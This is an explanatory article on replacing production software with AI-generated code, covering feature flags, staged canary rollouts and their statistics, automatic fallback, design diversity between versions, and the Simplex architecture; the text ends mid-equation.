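# Replacing production software with AI-generated code: feature flags, automatic fallback and regression gates

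## What gets replaced, and the three safeguards

Production software is the code that does an organisation's live work, such as pricing orders or serving web pages. Companies have always had to replace it occasionally, and many now have AI write the replacement. An AI agent, a language model that can edit files, run commands and act on the results, reads the old code and writes the new code. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) lists X's web app and the program behind GitHub's Copilot coding agent among the systems that companies rebuilt with agents in 2026.

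The old code usually works, so the main danger is that its replacement will be worse. Companies rely on three safeguards against that. A *feature flag* is a setting, read while the program runs, that determines which of two code paths a request or a user gets. *Fallback* is the automatic use of the old code when the new code fails a check while handling live work. A *regression gate* is a rule in the automatic testing system that blocks a change if behaviour, speed or another measure is worse than the baseline. All three safeguards predate AI agents and were developed around code that people wrote at human speed.

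### Ports, rewrites and discovered algorithms

Here, an *artifact* is code that a model writes and a company puts into service, such as a function, a ported program, a scheduling rule or a compiled kernel (a small, heavily used routine built for a particular chip). It is ordinary code that runs without the model, and an engineer can read it, test it and run it again on the same input. A shop's chatbot that sends every question to a model and passes on the reply raises other problems and is outside the subject. Some products include both kinds of software. GitHub's Copilot calls models constantly, but the runtime around those calls, which GitHub moved to a new language in 2026, is a conventional program.

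Whether a replacement is correct depends on what the company wanted. A *port* should behave exactly like the old program, usually in another programming language, so the old program serves as the specification. Engineers give both versions the same inputs and treat any difference in output as a possible fault. This is called a *differential test*, and agreement between the two versions on the behaviour that users depend on is called *parity*. According to Engineer's Codex, having the old program as a specification makes replacement well suited to agents, but they miss the old system's hidden behaviour.

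A *rewrite*, by contrast, is meant to improve on the old program, so some differences in output are intended and others are mistakes. A comparison tool cannot tell them apart, so somebody has to go through them and decide. The old program's behaviour does not settle which differences are mistakes. The software consultant Martin Fowler warns in *Strangler Fig* (2024) that the details of existing behaviour are often hard to work out, and that nobody really wants much of it.

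A *newly discovered algorithm* is not meant to reproduce the old one's output. Suppose an AI search produces a new rule for packing boxes into vans. Any plan that fits is valid, and the new rule's plans will nearly always differ from the old rule's, so a difference is not evidence of a fault. Engineers need to check separately that each plan is valid (no van overweight, no box left behind) and measure how good it is, for example by counting the vans used per day. If that measure leaves out something that matters, such as the time drivers spend unloading, the new rule can score well and still be worse overall than the old one.

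### One function, from first test to deletion

A hypothetical shop has a checkout function that takes a parcel's weight, size and destination and returns a shipping price. The function is ten years old, and the shop wants to stop using the language it is written in. An AI agent writes a port in another language. The original function is now the *legacy path*, the existing code that can still do the job for as long as the shop keeps it.

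The agent submits the port as a pull request, a proposed change that stays out of the shared code until a person or a rule merges it. This triggers *continuous integration* (CI), which automatically builds and tests every proposed change. The shop's CI runs the function's existing tests, then a differential test that sends a million past orders through both versions. The regression gate blocks the change if any price differs or the new version is slower. Suppose 212 prices differ, all for parcels to islands, where the old function rounds the weight up before adding a surcharge. The gate blocks the change, the agent corrects the rounding, the next run passes and an engineer approves the merge. Until the merge, the shop can discard the change by closing the pull request, since the new code isn't yet handling customers' orders.

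The merged code ships with its flag off. Hodgson (2017), in *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)*, recommends the convention that off means existing behaviour and on means new behaviour. The program checks the flag's current value and calls either the old function or the new one. Since an operator can change that value later, Hodgson advises testing the program with the flag on and with it off before release.

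The next step is a *shadow run*, in which the shop runs the new function on real requests but still gives customers the old function's answers, and logs every disagreement. arc42, a reference site for software architects, calls this dark launching. Real baskets include cases that nobody saved for the tests, such as a gift card with no weight or a postcode that came into use last week. An engineer reads the log and decides which answer is right in each case. Sometimes the old function is wrong, and the shop must choose whether to copy its bug. If the extra work slows the servers, the team can switch off the shadow run without customers noticing.

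A shadow run is this easy only because calculating a price has no side effects. Running a card-charging function twice would charge the card twice. Code that stores data needs a more elaborate setup, such as the one in Microsoft's guidance on gradual migration, where the new system writes to the old and new databases in parallel and keeps reading from the old one to check that the two agree.

The shop is now ready for a *staged rollout*, giving the new version to a growing share of users or machines, with checks between steps. The first small share is the *canary*. In Hodgson's worked example, 1% of users get the new code, chosen by arithmetic on the user ID so that each person gets the same version on every visit. The shop's team compares completed orders, complaints and shipping costs between the 1% and everyone else, and the engineer on duty can stop the trial at any time.

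During the canary, fallback also covers individual requests. If the new function crashes, takes longer than a tenth of a second or returns a negative price, the checkout calls the legacy path without the customer noticing. A *rollback* returns the whole service, or a share of it, to the earlier version, and here it takes one change to the flag. Neither fallback nor rollback protects against a *silent error*, a wrong result that raises no exception, alarm or visible failure, such as a price of €4.90 that should have been €5.90. Even when someone spots the error, turning the flag off will not recover the money lost on parcels that have already shipped.

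If the numbers look right, the team increases the share, perhaps to 5%, then 25%, then everyone. At 100%, no group remains on the old version for comparison. The shop keeps the flag as a *kill switch*, which can turn off a code path at once without a new deployment (putting a new version onto the machines that run it). But the old function can become outdated. If the carrier raises its rates in March and an engineer updates only the new function, using the kill switch brings back last year's prices.

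Some weeks later an engineer deletes the old function and its flag. Hodgson points out that each flag adds branches to the code and doubles some of the testing, and he cites the trading firm Knight Capital's $460 million loss as a warning about managing flags badly. Deletion also removes fallback, the kill switch and the differential test, since all of them need the old function. To go back after that, an engineer has to recover the old function from the version history, adapt it to the code that has changed around it, and send it through CI as a new change, which may take a day instead of seconds.

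### Where the practices came from

For most of the history of commercial software, the standard advice was not to replace a working program. Joel Spolsky gave the best-known version in *Things You Should Never Do, Part I* (2000), an essay on his site Joel on Software. His example was Netscape, which decided to rewrite its browser from scratch and went almost three years without a major release while its market share collapsed. Spolsky argued that an old function looks messy because it contains bug fixes, such as one for machines short of memory or one for users who remove the floppy disk halfway through. Each of those bugs took weeks of real use to find, and a team that starts again throws the fixes away. He thought programmers underrate this loss because code is harder to read than to write.

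Four years later Fowler, in *Original Strangler Fig Application* (2004), described a way to replace a system without depending on a single cut-over date. Strangler figs seed in the upper branches of a tree and grow down around it over many years until the tree dies. Fowler proposed gradually growing a new system around the edges of the old one. Having worked on many rewrites, he observed that the new version often has to reproduce even the old bugs. His 2024 account adds that in practice the method needs seams, places where a team can split off one component and replace it separately, and temporary code that lets the old and new systems run side by side. People object to building something they will throw away, but Fowler answers that the lower risk and earlier benefit outweigh the extra work.

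The methods for replacing production software come from continuous delivery, the practice of keeping software ready to release at any time. Its founding book is Humble and Farley's *Continuous Delivery* (2010). Fowler's entry, also called *Continuous Delivery* (2013), distinguishes it from continuous deployment, in which every change that passes the automated pipeline goes live. Both practices favour small changes because less can go wrong in each one and faults are easier to fix. Humble, in *Continuous Delivery Sounds Great, but Will It Work Here?*, reports that Amazon released a change every 11.6 seconds on average in 2011, and cites four years of data in which high-performing teams were both faster and more stable. Those teams had invested heavily in automated tests, so the finding doesn't justify speeding up without them.

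Feature flags fitted this way of working because they let unfinished code sit in the live program, switched off. In *Feature Flag*, Fowler recommends this use only when a team can neither release the feature in small pieces nor build it first and add its visible entry point last.

### What AI changed

When Spolsky warned against rewrites, he assumed that they take years. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner reports that agents ported Bun, a 535,496-line program for running JavaScript, to the Rust language in 11 days for about $165,000. He estimates that three engineers would have needed a year. (Anthropic, whose model did the work, owns Bun.) Sumner's estimate is a guess by the person who ran the project, but even a large error would leave the agents much faster. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that GitHub's move of its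 Copilot runtime to Rust produced more than 800,000 lines in about 14.5 weeks. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026) says a rewrite of that size was unaffordable before agents. The programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2026), concluded that a choice of programming language no longer locks a project in.

The number of ordinary changes has also grown. In *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (2026), Microsoft's Bas Brekelmans describes a day in October when nine engineers merged 1,211 pull requests, about 135 each, or one every three and a half minutes of an eight-hour day. Agents wrote most of the code. Automated checks and agent reviewers examined every change, while the engineers focused on the riskier ones and on cases where the checks or reviewers disagreed.

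The share of code that goes live without any person reading it is harder to establish than the share written by AI. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* puts Google's AI share at 25% in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% in 2026, but Google also says that human developers review this code. Boris Cherny, who heads Anthropic's Claude Code tool, said the share at Anthropic was "pretty much 100%" by January 2026 (Nolan, 2026). Neither figure measures how much code goes unread. Some teams do stop reading code on purpose. *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (Willison, 2026) describes a group whose agents write and test software with no human review. For companies in general, *What is AI Engineering?* by Faros, which sells tools for measuring engineering work, gives a rough indication, reporting that 31% more pull requests are merging without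 any review.

Agents have made writing code much faster, but people still review it at the same speed, so more depends on the tests. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) asks why anyone should trust Bun's test suite to catch the faults in a million new lines that no person had reviewed, when the same suite had missed so many bugs in the old code. Kelley is not neutral, having led the project behind Zig, the language Bun abandoned, but the question applies to every regression gate.

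### Questions for the evidence

*When AI Writes More Code, Safety Becomes the Bottleneck* (Gopalsamy, 2026) traces the fear of large changes to three uncertainties: what else will break, how anyone will know, and how quickly the team can recover. The same uncertainties apply when AI-written code replaces existing software. The new code may not work as the old code did, including in ways nobody wrote down. The company may not notice a fault, or may notice only after it has reached many customers. It may then be unable to go back, or find that the old version no longer works.

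When a machine writes the code, it also becomes pressing to ask whether the code is secure and who understands it. The shop's new function could price every parcel correctly and still let an attacker read other customers' addresses, and a canary release used only by honest shoppers would not reveal the flaw. Over ten years of repairs, a few people at the shop had learned why island parcels round up. The agent reproduced the rule in an afternoon, but somebody will need to know what that line is for when the carrier next changes its terms.

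## Feature flags and staged rollout: what a small trial can detect

In the shop's shipping function, the code behind the feature flag might look like this:

```
function shipping_price(order):
    if flag_on("new_shipping_price", order.user_id):
        return new_price(order)
    else:
        return old_price(order)

function flag_on(name, user_id):
    setting = local_settings[name]
    if setting is missing:  return false      # default: existing behaviour
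    if setting.killed:      return false      # kill switch
    bucket = hash(name + user_id) mod 10000   # a number from 0 to 9999
    return bucket < setting.percent * 100
```

The hash function turns the flag's name and the customer's ID into a number that looks random but is the same on every visit. At 1%, customers in buckets 0 to 99 get the new function. Raising the share to 5% adds buckets 100 to 499 and keeps the first group on the new function. Including the flag's name gives each flag a different 1% of customers. Without it, the same people would be first to try every change, and a fault in one new feature would distort the figures for all the others.

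A central service usually stores the settings, and each server keeps a local copy that it refreshes every few seconds. If the central service fails, running servers keep using their last copy, but a server that has just started has no copy and uses the default written into the code. The default here is off, as it is in the sample code from the delivery company DoorDash in *Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chandratre and Datar, 2026). That is sensible in the first week, but a year later it can reactivate the outdated old function on any server that restarts during an outage of the central service. Operators also lose the kill switch during an outage, because changed settings no longer reach the servers.

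A kill switch has to be in place before anyone needs it. As paddo (2026) points out in *The Rollback Is the Product*, adding one during an outage requires the deployment that the team is trying to avoid. The old code path also has to work. If an engineer has dropped a database column that the old function reads, switching back replaces one fault with another.

A monitoring job can operate the switch without anyone watching, by comparing error rates every minute and setting `killed` to true when the new version looks worse. Slack spent a quarter building automatic monitoring of its main backend, then added automatic rollback. It reports that many rollbacks have kept the effect on customers below ten minutes.

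Teams can also run a canary without a flag by installing the new version on a few machines and sending them a share of the traffic. The smallest possible share then depends on how many copies of the service are running. Dauginis and Chen, in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, describe this problem at CloudKitchens, which handles restaurant delivery orders. The company added two copies to a service that had 18, one running the new code and one running the old code for comparison, so the new version received 5% of the traffic. When a service had only two copies to start with, the new version received 25%. At 1,000 orders a minute, a bad release at 5% reaches 150 customers even if the rollback takes only three minutes. CloudKitchens got smaller shares by setting them in the load balancer, the component that distributes requests among the copies.

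### Comparing the old and new versions

Judging whether the canary is doing worse than the old version can mean checking hundreds of graphs, which people do slowly and inconsistently. In 2018, Google and Netflix released Kayenta, a tool that automates the decision. Kaul and Phillips describe a typical set-up in *Introducing Kayenta*. About 1% of traffic goes to the canary, which usually has three copies, and three fresh copies of the old code serve as a baseline. The baseline copies are fresh because a program that has just started often runs slower than one that has been up for weeks, so comparing the canary with long-running servers would make it look worse than it is. Kayenta tests each metric the team has chosen, such as errors or processor use, and combines the results into a score from 0 to 100. Based on that score, it promotes the canary, refers the decision to a person or triggers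 a rollback.

A staged rollout that compares a new version with the old one is a controlled experiment, like an A/B test of two web pages. Uber treats its rollouts this way, with the customers who get a new feature as the treatment group and everyone else as the control. Google's internal canary service also works this way, according to ACM Queue (2018). The experiment only measures the new version relative to the old, so if both share a fault, the comparison shows no difference and the canary passes.

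Spinnaker's *How canary judgment works* describes the default rules of Kayenta, which plugs into the Spinnaker deployment system. For each metric, Kayenta runs a Mann-Whitney U test, which compares two sets of measurements by rank order and so does not assume a bell curve. Kayenta counts a metric as worse only if the 98% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely outside a tolerance band around zero and the ratio of the canary's average to the baseline's exceeds a limit that the team sets. In one of Spinnaker's worked examples, the limit is a 20% rise in response time. The canary is 23% slower but still passes, because the measurements vary so much that the confidence interval is too wide to lie entirely outside the band. A pass can therefore mean either that the two versions are equally fast or that the data were too noisy to tell.

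Kayenta scores a canary by the weighted share of its metrics that passed. If 19 of 20 equally weighted metrics pass, the canary scores 95, and a team with a pass mark of 90 will ship it whichever metric failed. Teams can prevent this by marking a metric as critical, so that the whole score drops to zero if that metric deteriorates enough. They can also have Kayenta replace missing values with zeros, which makes sense for error counts because a service with no errors often records nothing. But if error monitoring has broken for both the canary and the baseline, Kayenta compares zeros with zeros and passes the metric.

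Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), engineers at Netflix, report in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* that developers ran Kayenta's tests repeatedly during a canary to catch faults early, although the tests are valid only if run once. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate stops 5% of faultless releases if a developer runs it once at the end of the trial, but about 19% if the developer runs it at ten evenly spaced points and stops at the first alarm. Lindon and colleagues replaced these tests with sequential ones, which keep the false-alarm rate below its limit however often developers check the results. They also added a rule for ending the trial once any remaining difference is too small to matter, because otherwise a test of two identical versions could run forever.

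The other weakness of many earlier canary methods was that they compared averages. Netflix measures the delay between pressing play and the start of the video. A new version can make a few very long waits longer without changing the average delay, and those waits fall on people with slow connections, who are already the most likely to leave. Lindon and colleagues therefore test whether the new version shifts any part of the distribution towards longer delays. If F(x) is the share of plays that start within x milliseconds, the new version is acceptable when its F(x) is at least as high as the old version's for every x. The new version is then no worse under any measure of harm that rises with the delay, so engineers don't have to agree on how bad a ten-second wait is.

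Even this needs a lot of data. In the simplest form of the method, which checks the results once at the end, the margin of error on F(x) is √(ln(2/α)/2n), where n is the number of plays and α is the permitted chance of error. With 100,000 plays and α at 5%, the margin is 0.43 percentage points, so a severe delay that affects one play in a thousand falls within it.

False alarms are also a problem. If a service has 20 independent metrics and each has a 2% chance of a false alarm, about a third of faultless releases will set off at least one. CloudKitchens at first rolled back a release when any check failed, and the unnecessary rollbacks frustrated engineers. According to Dauginis and Chen, the company now sorts its checks by how reliable they have been: the most reliable roll a release back immediately, less proven ones page an engineer, and new ones only write to a log. It also added Fisher's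 exact test, which compares proportions, such as failed requests out of all requests, and works better on small samples.

Several companies have published figures on how often canaries stop a release. Before CloudKitchens used canaries, bad deployments triggered well over 75% of its outages. In the third quarter of 2025, its canaries blocked more than 1,100 releases, 82% more than in the previous quarter, while the number of canary releases rose by 28%. Google Cloud cites an estimate by the navigation app Waze that canaries can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services. The payments company Stripe (2023) wrote in its annual letter that it deployed its core payments software 5,978 times in 2022, and that 1,100 of those deployments (about 18%) failed its acceptance criteria and rolled back automatically.

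Stripe's figure counts alarms, although it is often taken as a count of faults caught. As paddo notes, Stripe never said how many of the alarms were false. At the rates in the peeking example above, badly run tests could produce a figure like 18% even if every release were faultless, though nothing suggests that Stripe's tests were badly run. The figure also predates coding agents, so it describes changes made by people. CloudKitchens tries to separate real faults from false alarms by having staff label a random sample of releases and a language model classify the rest. It calls the 1,100 blocked releases bad and says that many, but not all, could have harmed users.

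### How much a clean trial shows

Suppose a service handles 10 million requests a day, and a 1% canary runs for a day without a failure in its 100,000 requests. If requests fail independently and the new version's true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%, which is approximately −ln(0.05)/n, usually rounded to 3/n. Here the bound is 3 in 100,000, so the clean run is still consistent with a failure rate that would cause 300 failures a day at full traffic.

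Rarer faults will usually get through. If the new version fails on one request in a million, the canary will produce 0.1 failures on average, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.1), about 9.5%. At full traffic the same fault occurs ten times a day on average. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the team needs about 3 million requests, which takes a month at 1% of traffic or about seven hours at 100%.

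Those sums are generous to the canary, because they assume that one failure is enough to raise the alarm. Most services have some errors all the time. If the old version fails on 0.10% of requests, a day's canary will contain about 100 errors anyway, and one more will go unnoticed unless it is of a kind nobody has seen before. The team then has to tell one error rate from another. For a test at 5% significance with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the given size), the number of requests each version needs is approximately

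n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. With the old version at 0.10%, the formula gives these results:

| New version's error rate | Requests per version | Time at 1% of traffic | Extra failures a day at full traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20% | 23,500 | under 6 hours | 10,000 |
| 0.12% | 431,000 | 4.3 days | 2,000 |
| 0.11% | 1.65 million | 16.5 days | 1,000 |

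The difference is squared in the formula, so halving it roughly quadruples the traffic needed. A canary detects a plainly broken version within hours, but a slightly worse version can pass a one-day trial and then cause 2,000 extra failures every day. The team could save time by comparing the canary with all the remaining traffic instead of an equally small baseline. This would cut the requirement for the 0.12% case to somewhat over 200,000 canary requests, but the team would lose the fresh baseline that Kayenta uses to cancel out start-up effects.

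Later stages of a rollout add far more evidence than the first one. paddo reports that the hosting company Vercel moves a release through 5%, 10%, 25% and 50% of users, with six hours at each stage. On a service with 10 million evenly spread requests a day, the 5% stage covers 125,000 requests and has a 12% chance of triggering a fault that affects one request in a million. All four stages together cover 2.25 million requests, which raises the chance to 89%, but getting that extra evidence means exposing half the users to the new version.

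Traffic also runs short when there are many changes to test. A canary and its baseline, at 1% each, take up 2% of requests, so the service can run 50 separate trials at a time. If each lasts 4.3 days, it can finish about 12 a day. The nine Microsoft engineers who merged 1,211 changes in a day with the help of agents would have needed about a hundred times as much traffic to test each change separately. Flags with independent hashes partly solve the problem, because one customer can take part in many trials at once, but the trials can then interfere with each other. Most teams release changes in batches instead, and when a batch fails, somebody has to work out which change caused the failure.

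### Faults that more traffic will not reveal

These calculations assume that the canary's requests are representative of future requests. That assumption fails for some faults, and a larger sample of the same kind does not help detect them.

The simplest case is a fault that appears only on certain dates. A canary that runs from 10 to 14 March doesn't cover month-end invoicing, a change of tax year or 29 February. If the new billing code fails only on the last day of the month, this trial won't reveal the fault, whether the canary gets 1% of traffic or 50%. Engineers can look for such faults before release by running the tests with the clock set forward or by replaying last month's closing data through the new code.

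A small trial can miss problems caused by load. Suppose the old function makes one database query per request and the new one makes three. At 1% of traffic, the database gets 2% more queries, which nobody will notice. At 100%, it gets three times as many and may collapse. If the database does slow down during the canary, the baseline slows down too, because both versions use the same database. The slowdown would then appear in the absolute figures but not in the comparison between the two versions.

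The 3/n rule is less reliable when a fault is concentrated in a few customers, because requests from the same customer do not fail independently. Suppose each customer of the 10-million-request service sends 20 requests a day. There are then 500,000 customers, and 5,000 of them are in the canary. If a fault breaks every request from the customers it affects, the canary has run 5,000 independent trials rather than 100,000. The upper bound is then 3 in 5,000 customers, or 300 across the whole service, who would send 6,000 failing requests a day. Running the canary for another week doesn't help, because the hash picks the same 5,000 customers every day. The team has to raise the share or draw a new group. Even with a new group, a 1% canary will probably miss a fault that affects very few customers. If the fault affects only three large accounts, the chance that the canary includes any of them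 is about 3%.

Some changes harm the machines outside the canary. Dauginis and Chen describe outages at CloudKitchens in which a release changed shared data to a format that older code could not read. The canary could read the new format, so it had a lower error rate than the rest of the service, which made the faulty release look like an improvement.

Some harm does not show up in any metric. If a new version deletes an endpoint (an address at which a program accepts requests) by mistake, the canary has no figures for it to compare with the baseline's, and the software cannot determine whether the deletion was intentional. CloudKitchens now also follows whole transactions across its most important services and checks that as many get through as before. This would catch a missing endpoint that those transactions rely on, but not an error such as the shop's underpriced parcel, because the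 order still goes through. The shop could record the average price per parcel, but someone has to think of that before the rollout. paddo argues that six hours at 5% of users reveals nothing about harm that shows up only in complaints three weeks later.

A flag also controls only the code behind it. Configuration files and database permissions often change through a separate process with no flag or canary, and several of the largest recent outages began with such changes.

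### What flags cost

Each flag doubles the number of possible configurations, so n flags allow 2ⁿ. Ten flags give 1,024 and twenty give more than a million, too many to test one by one. Most flags don't interact, which makes the problem smaller, and eight carefully chosen test runs can cover every combination of settings for every pair among 20 flags. Those runs can still miss faults that need three or more particular settings. A canary also helps little with interactions, because if two new features are each on for an independent 1% of customers, only one customer in 10,000 has both. On the example service, that is about 1,000 requests a day.

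Stale flags also pile up. A flag is stale when everyone has the new version and nobody intends to go back, but the `if` statement and the old function are still in the program. Programmers keep reading, compiling and testing code that no longer runs, and it can start running again by accident. Chandratre and Datar trace Knight Capital's loss to a stale flag that the firm reused during a deployment, which set off 45 minutes of unintended trades. They also cite research on open-source projects in which about a quarter of flags had lasted more than eight years.

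Feature flags make fast, AI-written changes tolerable, but they also add code that someone later has to remove. Companies that put everything behind a flag accumulate them quickly. DoorDash has more than 56,000 flags across 623 code repositories, adds about 2,300 a month and counts 1,659 as stale. Atlassian, which makes workplace software, requires flags for new features. An engineer there reports that 160 flags had been created for one service since it began, 40 of them in the latest 60 days, and says AI is increasing the rate.

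Both companies have handed flag removal to AI agents. At DoorDash, removing a flag means changing between 3 and 20 files, because the flag's name, the function that reads it and the code that depends on it are in different places. A flag whose default in the code is off may have been on for every customer for a year, so a tool that looks only at the code could keep the wrong branch and silently undo the feature. DoorDash's system therefore starts by checking the live flag service for the value customers actually get, and an engineer confirms it. An agent then removes the flag in its own copy of the code, deletes tests for the dead branch, runs the remaining tests and opens a pull request.

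Chandratre and Datar examined the 50 most recent flags the system had worked on. Engineers accepted 31 of the pull requests unchanged and 14 more after small revisions, so 45 were usable. In the other five, the agent had missed one or two links in a long chain of function calls, and an engineer finished the cleanup. The average cleanup took 13.8 minutes, compared with the company's rough estimate of one to two hours by hand, and cost $4.79 in model charges. At that price, cleaning up the whole backlog of 1,659 flags would cost about $8,000, and engineers would still have to confirm values and review the changes.

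Atlassian's results came from a single service and its own coding tool, Rovo Dev. With a generic instruction to clean up flags, fixing the tool's output took longer than doing the job by hand. The engineers then wrote instructions specific to their code, and 5 of the first 9 pull requests needed no manual changes. After the tool revised these instructions using their feedback, the figure was 8 of 9. In the ninth, the agent missed some logic because the service had no test for it. By the time of writing, the tool had cleaned up 29 of 31 flags without intervention. That rate is higher than DoorDash's 31 out of 50, but Atlassian had tuned its instructions to one codebase, while DoorDash's flags came from several.

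DoorDash saw no bugs from its 50 flag removals. By the 3/n rule, that record is consistent with a true fault rate of up to about 6%, or nearly 100 faulty removals if the system worked through the whole backlog. These faults would be awkward to undo, since each removal deletes the switch as well as the old code. A flag becomes a candidate for removal after 90 days without a change. That period includes at least two month-ends, but DoorDash may well delete the old path before the new one has run through a year-end.

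## Automatic fallback to the old system: when it works and when it adds risk

Turning off a flag helps only after an engineer or a monitoring job has noticed a fault. Fallback works within a single request, so a customer can get the right price while the new function is broken. The shop's checkout might do it like this:

```
function safe_price(order):
    if breaker.open:  return old_price(order)
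    try:
        price = new_price(order)  within 100 ms
        if valid(price, order):  return price
    catch crash or timeout:
        continue
    breaker.count_failure()
    log(order)
    return old_price(order)
```

The simplest version has only the time limit and the `catch` line, so it covers crashes and delays. The limit must leave time for the old function to run afterwards. If the checkout has to respond within 300 milliseconds and the old function needs 50, the new one can take at most 250. A timeout doesn't always stop the new function, which may keep using the processor or write to the database after the old function has already done the job.

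The `valid` line also checks the answer itself. It can reject a price in the wrong currency, but it will accept a wrong price that looks plausible.

With GitHub's open-source Scientist library, a more cautious option, a programmer puts the old code in a block named `use` and the new code in a block named `try`. The library runs both in random order, catches any exception from the new code, records differences in result and running time, and always returns the old code's answer. This shadow run needs no fallback, and the team can use the recorded differences to estimate how often the new code is wrong before anyone depends on it. Because both versions run inside one function call, each request takes as long as the two together.

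The `breaker` in the code is a circuit breaker. Without one, every customer waits a tenth of a second for the new function even when it is down. The breaker counts failures and opens when there are too many, perhaps half of the last 100 requests. The checkout then goes straight to the legacy path. After 30 seconds or so, the breaker lets a few requests try the new function again and closes if they succeed. Breakers also limit retries. Brooker (2022), in *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?*, points out that overload often triggers retries, which then add to the overload.

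Automatic rollback returns the whole service to the old system when a monitoring job, like the one described in the previous section, detects that the service's health metrics have worsened. *Intelligent Elastic Feature Fading* (2026) describes a company that gradually withdraws input data from its production machine-learning models. If a metric crosses a preset threshold, the system can pause or reverse the withdrawal, and reversing it restores the original inputs immediately, without retraining.

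### How many wrong answers get through

Suppose the new code is wrong on a share e of requests, the checks catch a share c of those errors, and the legacy path fails at rate l. A customer gets a bad result if the checks miss the error, or if they catch it and the legacy path then fails too:

served error ≈ e(1 − c) + e·c·l

With e = 0.001, c = 0.7 and l = 0.0001, the result is 0.0003 + 0.00000007, or about 3 in 10,000. On a service with 10 million requests a day, the new code makes 10,000 errors. The checks catch 7,000, and the legacy path fails on about one of those. The other 3,000 are silent errors.

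| Share of errors caught | Legacy path's failure rate on those requests | Bad results a day |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.01% | 3,001 |
| 70% | 0 | 3,000 |
| 90% | 0.01% | 1,001 |
| 99% | 0.01% | 101 |
| 70% | 50% | 6,500 |

A legacy path that never failed would prevent one bad result a day, while raising the share of errors the checks catch from 70% to 90% would prevent 2,000. The old function on its own would have failed 1,000 times a day, so in this example the replacement triples the number of bad results even with fallback. To match the old function, the checks have to catch about 1 − l/e of the new code's errors, where l is the old function's error rate and e is the new code's. Here that is 90%.

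False alarms hardly affect the error rate, because when a check wrongly rejects a good answer, the old code nearly always gives another good one. But they increase the load on the old code. A check that rejects 2% of good answers sends it 200,000 extra requests a day.

### Versions that fail on the same requests

In the table's 50% row, the legacy path fails on half of the requests that make the new code fail. The formula requires this conditional rate, which can be far higher than the legacy path's overall failure rate. For example, if both functions crash on a postcode missing from a shared address file, the fallback will also fail on those requests.

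Identical copies of a program share every fault, so engineers of critical systems often add a version with a different design. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering work in critical industries, describes this design diversity as the established defence in nuclear control systems. How much design diversity helps depends on whether separately written programs fail independently.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification without discussing the work with each other. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After each program passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran it on the same million random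 cases and compared its output with that of a heavily tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But several programs failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight of the 27 failed together. Knight and Leveson had suspected this would happen because people tend to make the same mistakes in the hard parts of a problem, such as boundary conditions.

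In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. They used the original specification and 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, of which 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the million cases, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, and changing the language or the agent did not remove them.

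Ron and colleagues also grouped the programs in threes and took a majority vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, which they count as strong evidence that redundancy is useful. If the programs had failed independently, however, the group average would have been below one. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 11,844 had no failures, so a team that picks three versions at random has roughly a two-in-three chance of a great improvement. The remaining groups averaged about 416 failures, more than the average for a single program, so the team also has roughly a one-in-three chance of no improvement.

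A port is probably less independent of the old code than the programs in either experiment were of each other, because the agent uses that code as its specification and is supposed to copy its behaviour, bugs included. Fallback protects against faults that the translation introduced, but not against faults the old function already had or the failure of something both versions use, such as the carrier's rate service.

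### Simplex: a simple controller and a switch in time

In a 2001 paper, the computer scientist Lui Sha proposed relying on simplicity instead of diversity among versions. Foo's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on that paper, summarises its conclusion that reliability depends less on how much the versions differ than on having a simple, reliable core that keeps the critical functions running.

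*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a sorting program. A fast program that is too complicated to verify sorts a list under a time limit. A small verified component lets the program rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any, then checks in one pass that they are in order. If the fast program is late or wrong, a slow but very simple verified bubble sort sorts the list instead. The checks catch every error, so c is 1 and the output is always correct, whoever wrote the fast program. The guarantee on speed is much weaker, because a bubble sort can need 500 billion comparisons for a million items, while a fast method needs about 20 million.

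Few business functions can be checked so completely. Van packing comes close, since a program can confirm that a packing plan is valid, but the only way to confirm a shipping price is to calculate it again.

Aircraft control has the same difficulty, since no quick test can show that a steering command is correct. Sha's *Simplex architecture* instead checks whether a simple controller could still recover the aircraft after the command. If it could, the system carries out the command, even if it is wrong. If not, the simple controller takes over. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used Simplex to try out new controllers safely and to update control software while it was running, which is similar to what a company does when it replaces live code.

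Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a practical example. Its normal controller is complex and was new with the aircraft. The secondary controller uses control laws that were developed for the 747 and had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the 777 within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

Switching too late makes even a perfect backup useless. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, illustrate this with a car heading for a wall. A car two feet from the wall at 100 miles an hour hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can save it. If v is the speed, d the distance and a the strongest possible braking, the car can stop only while

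v² ≤ 2ad

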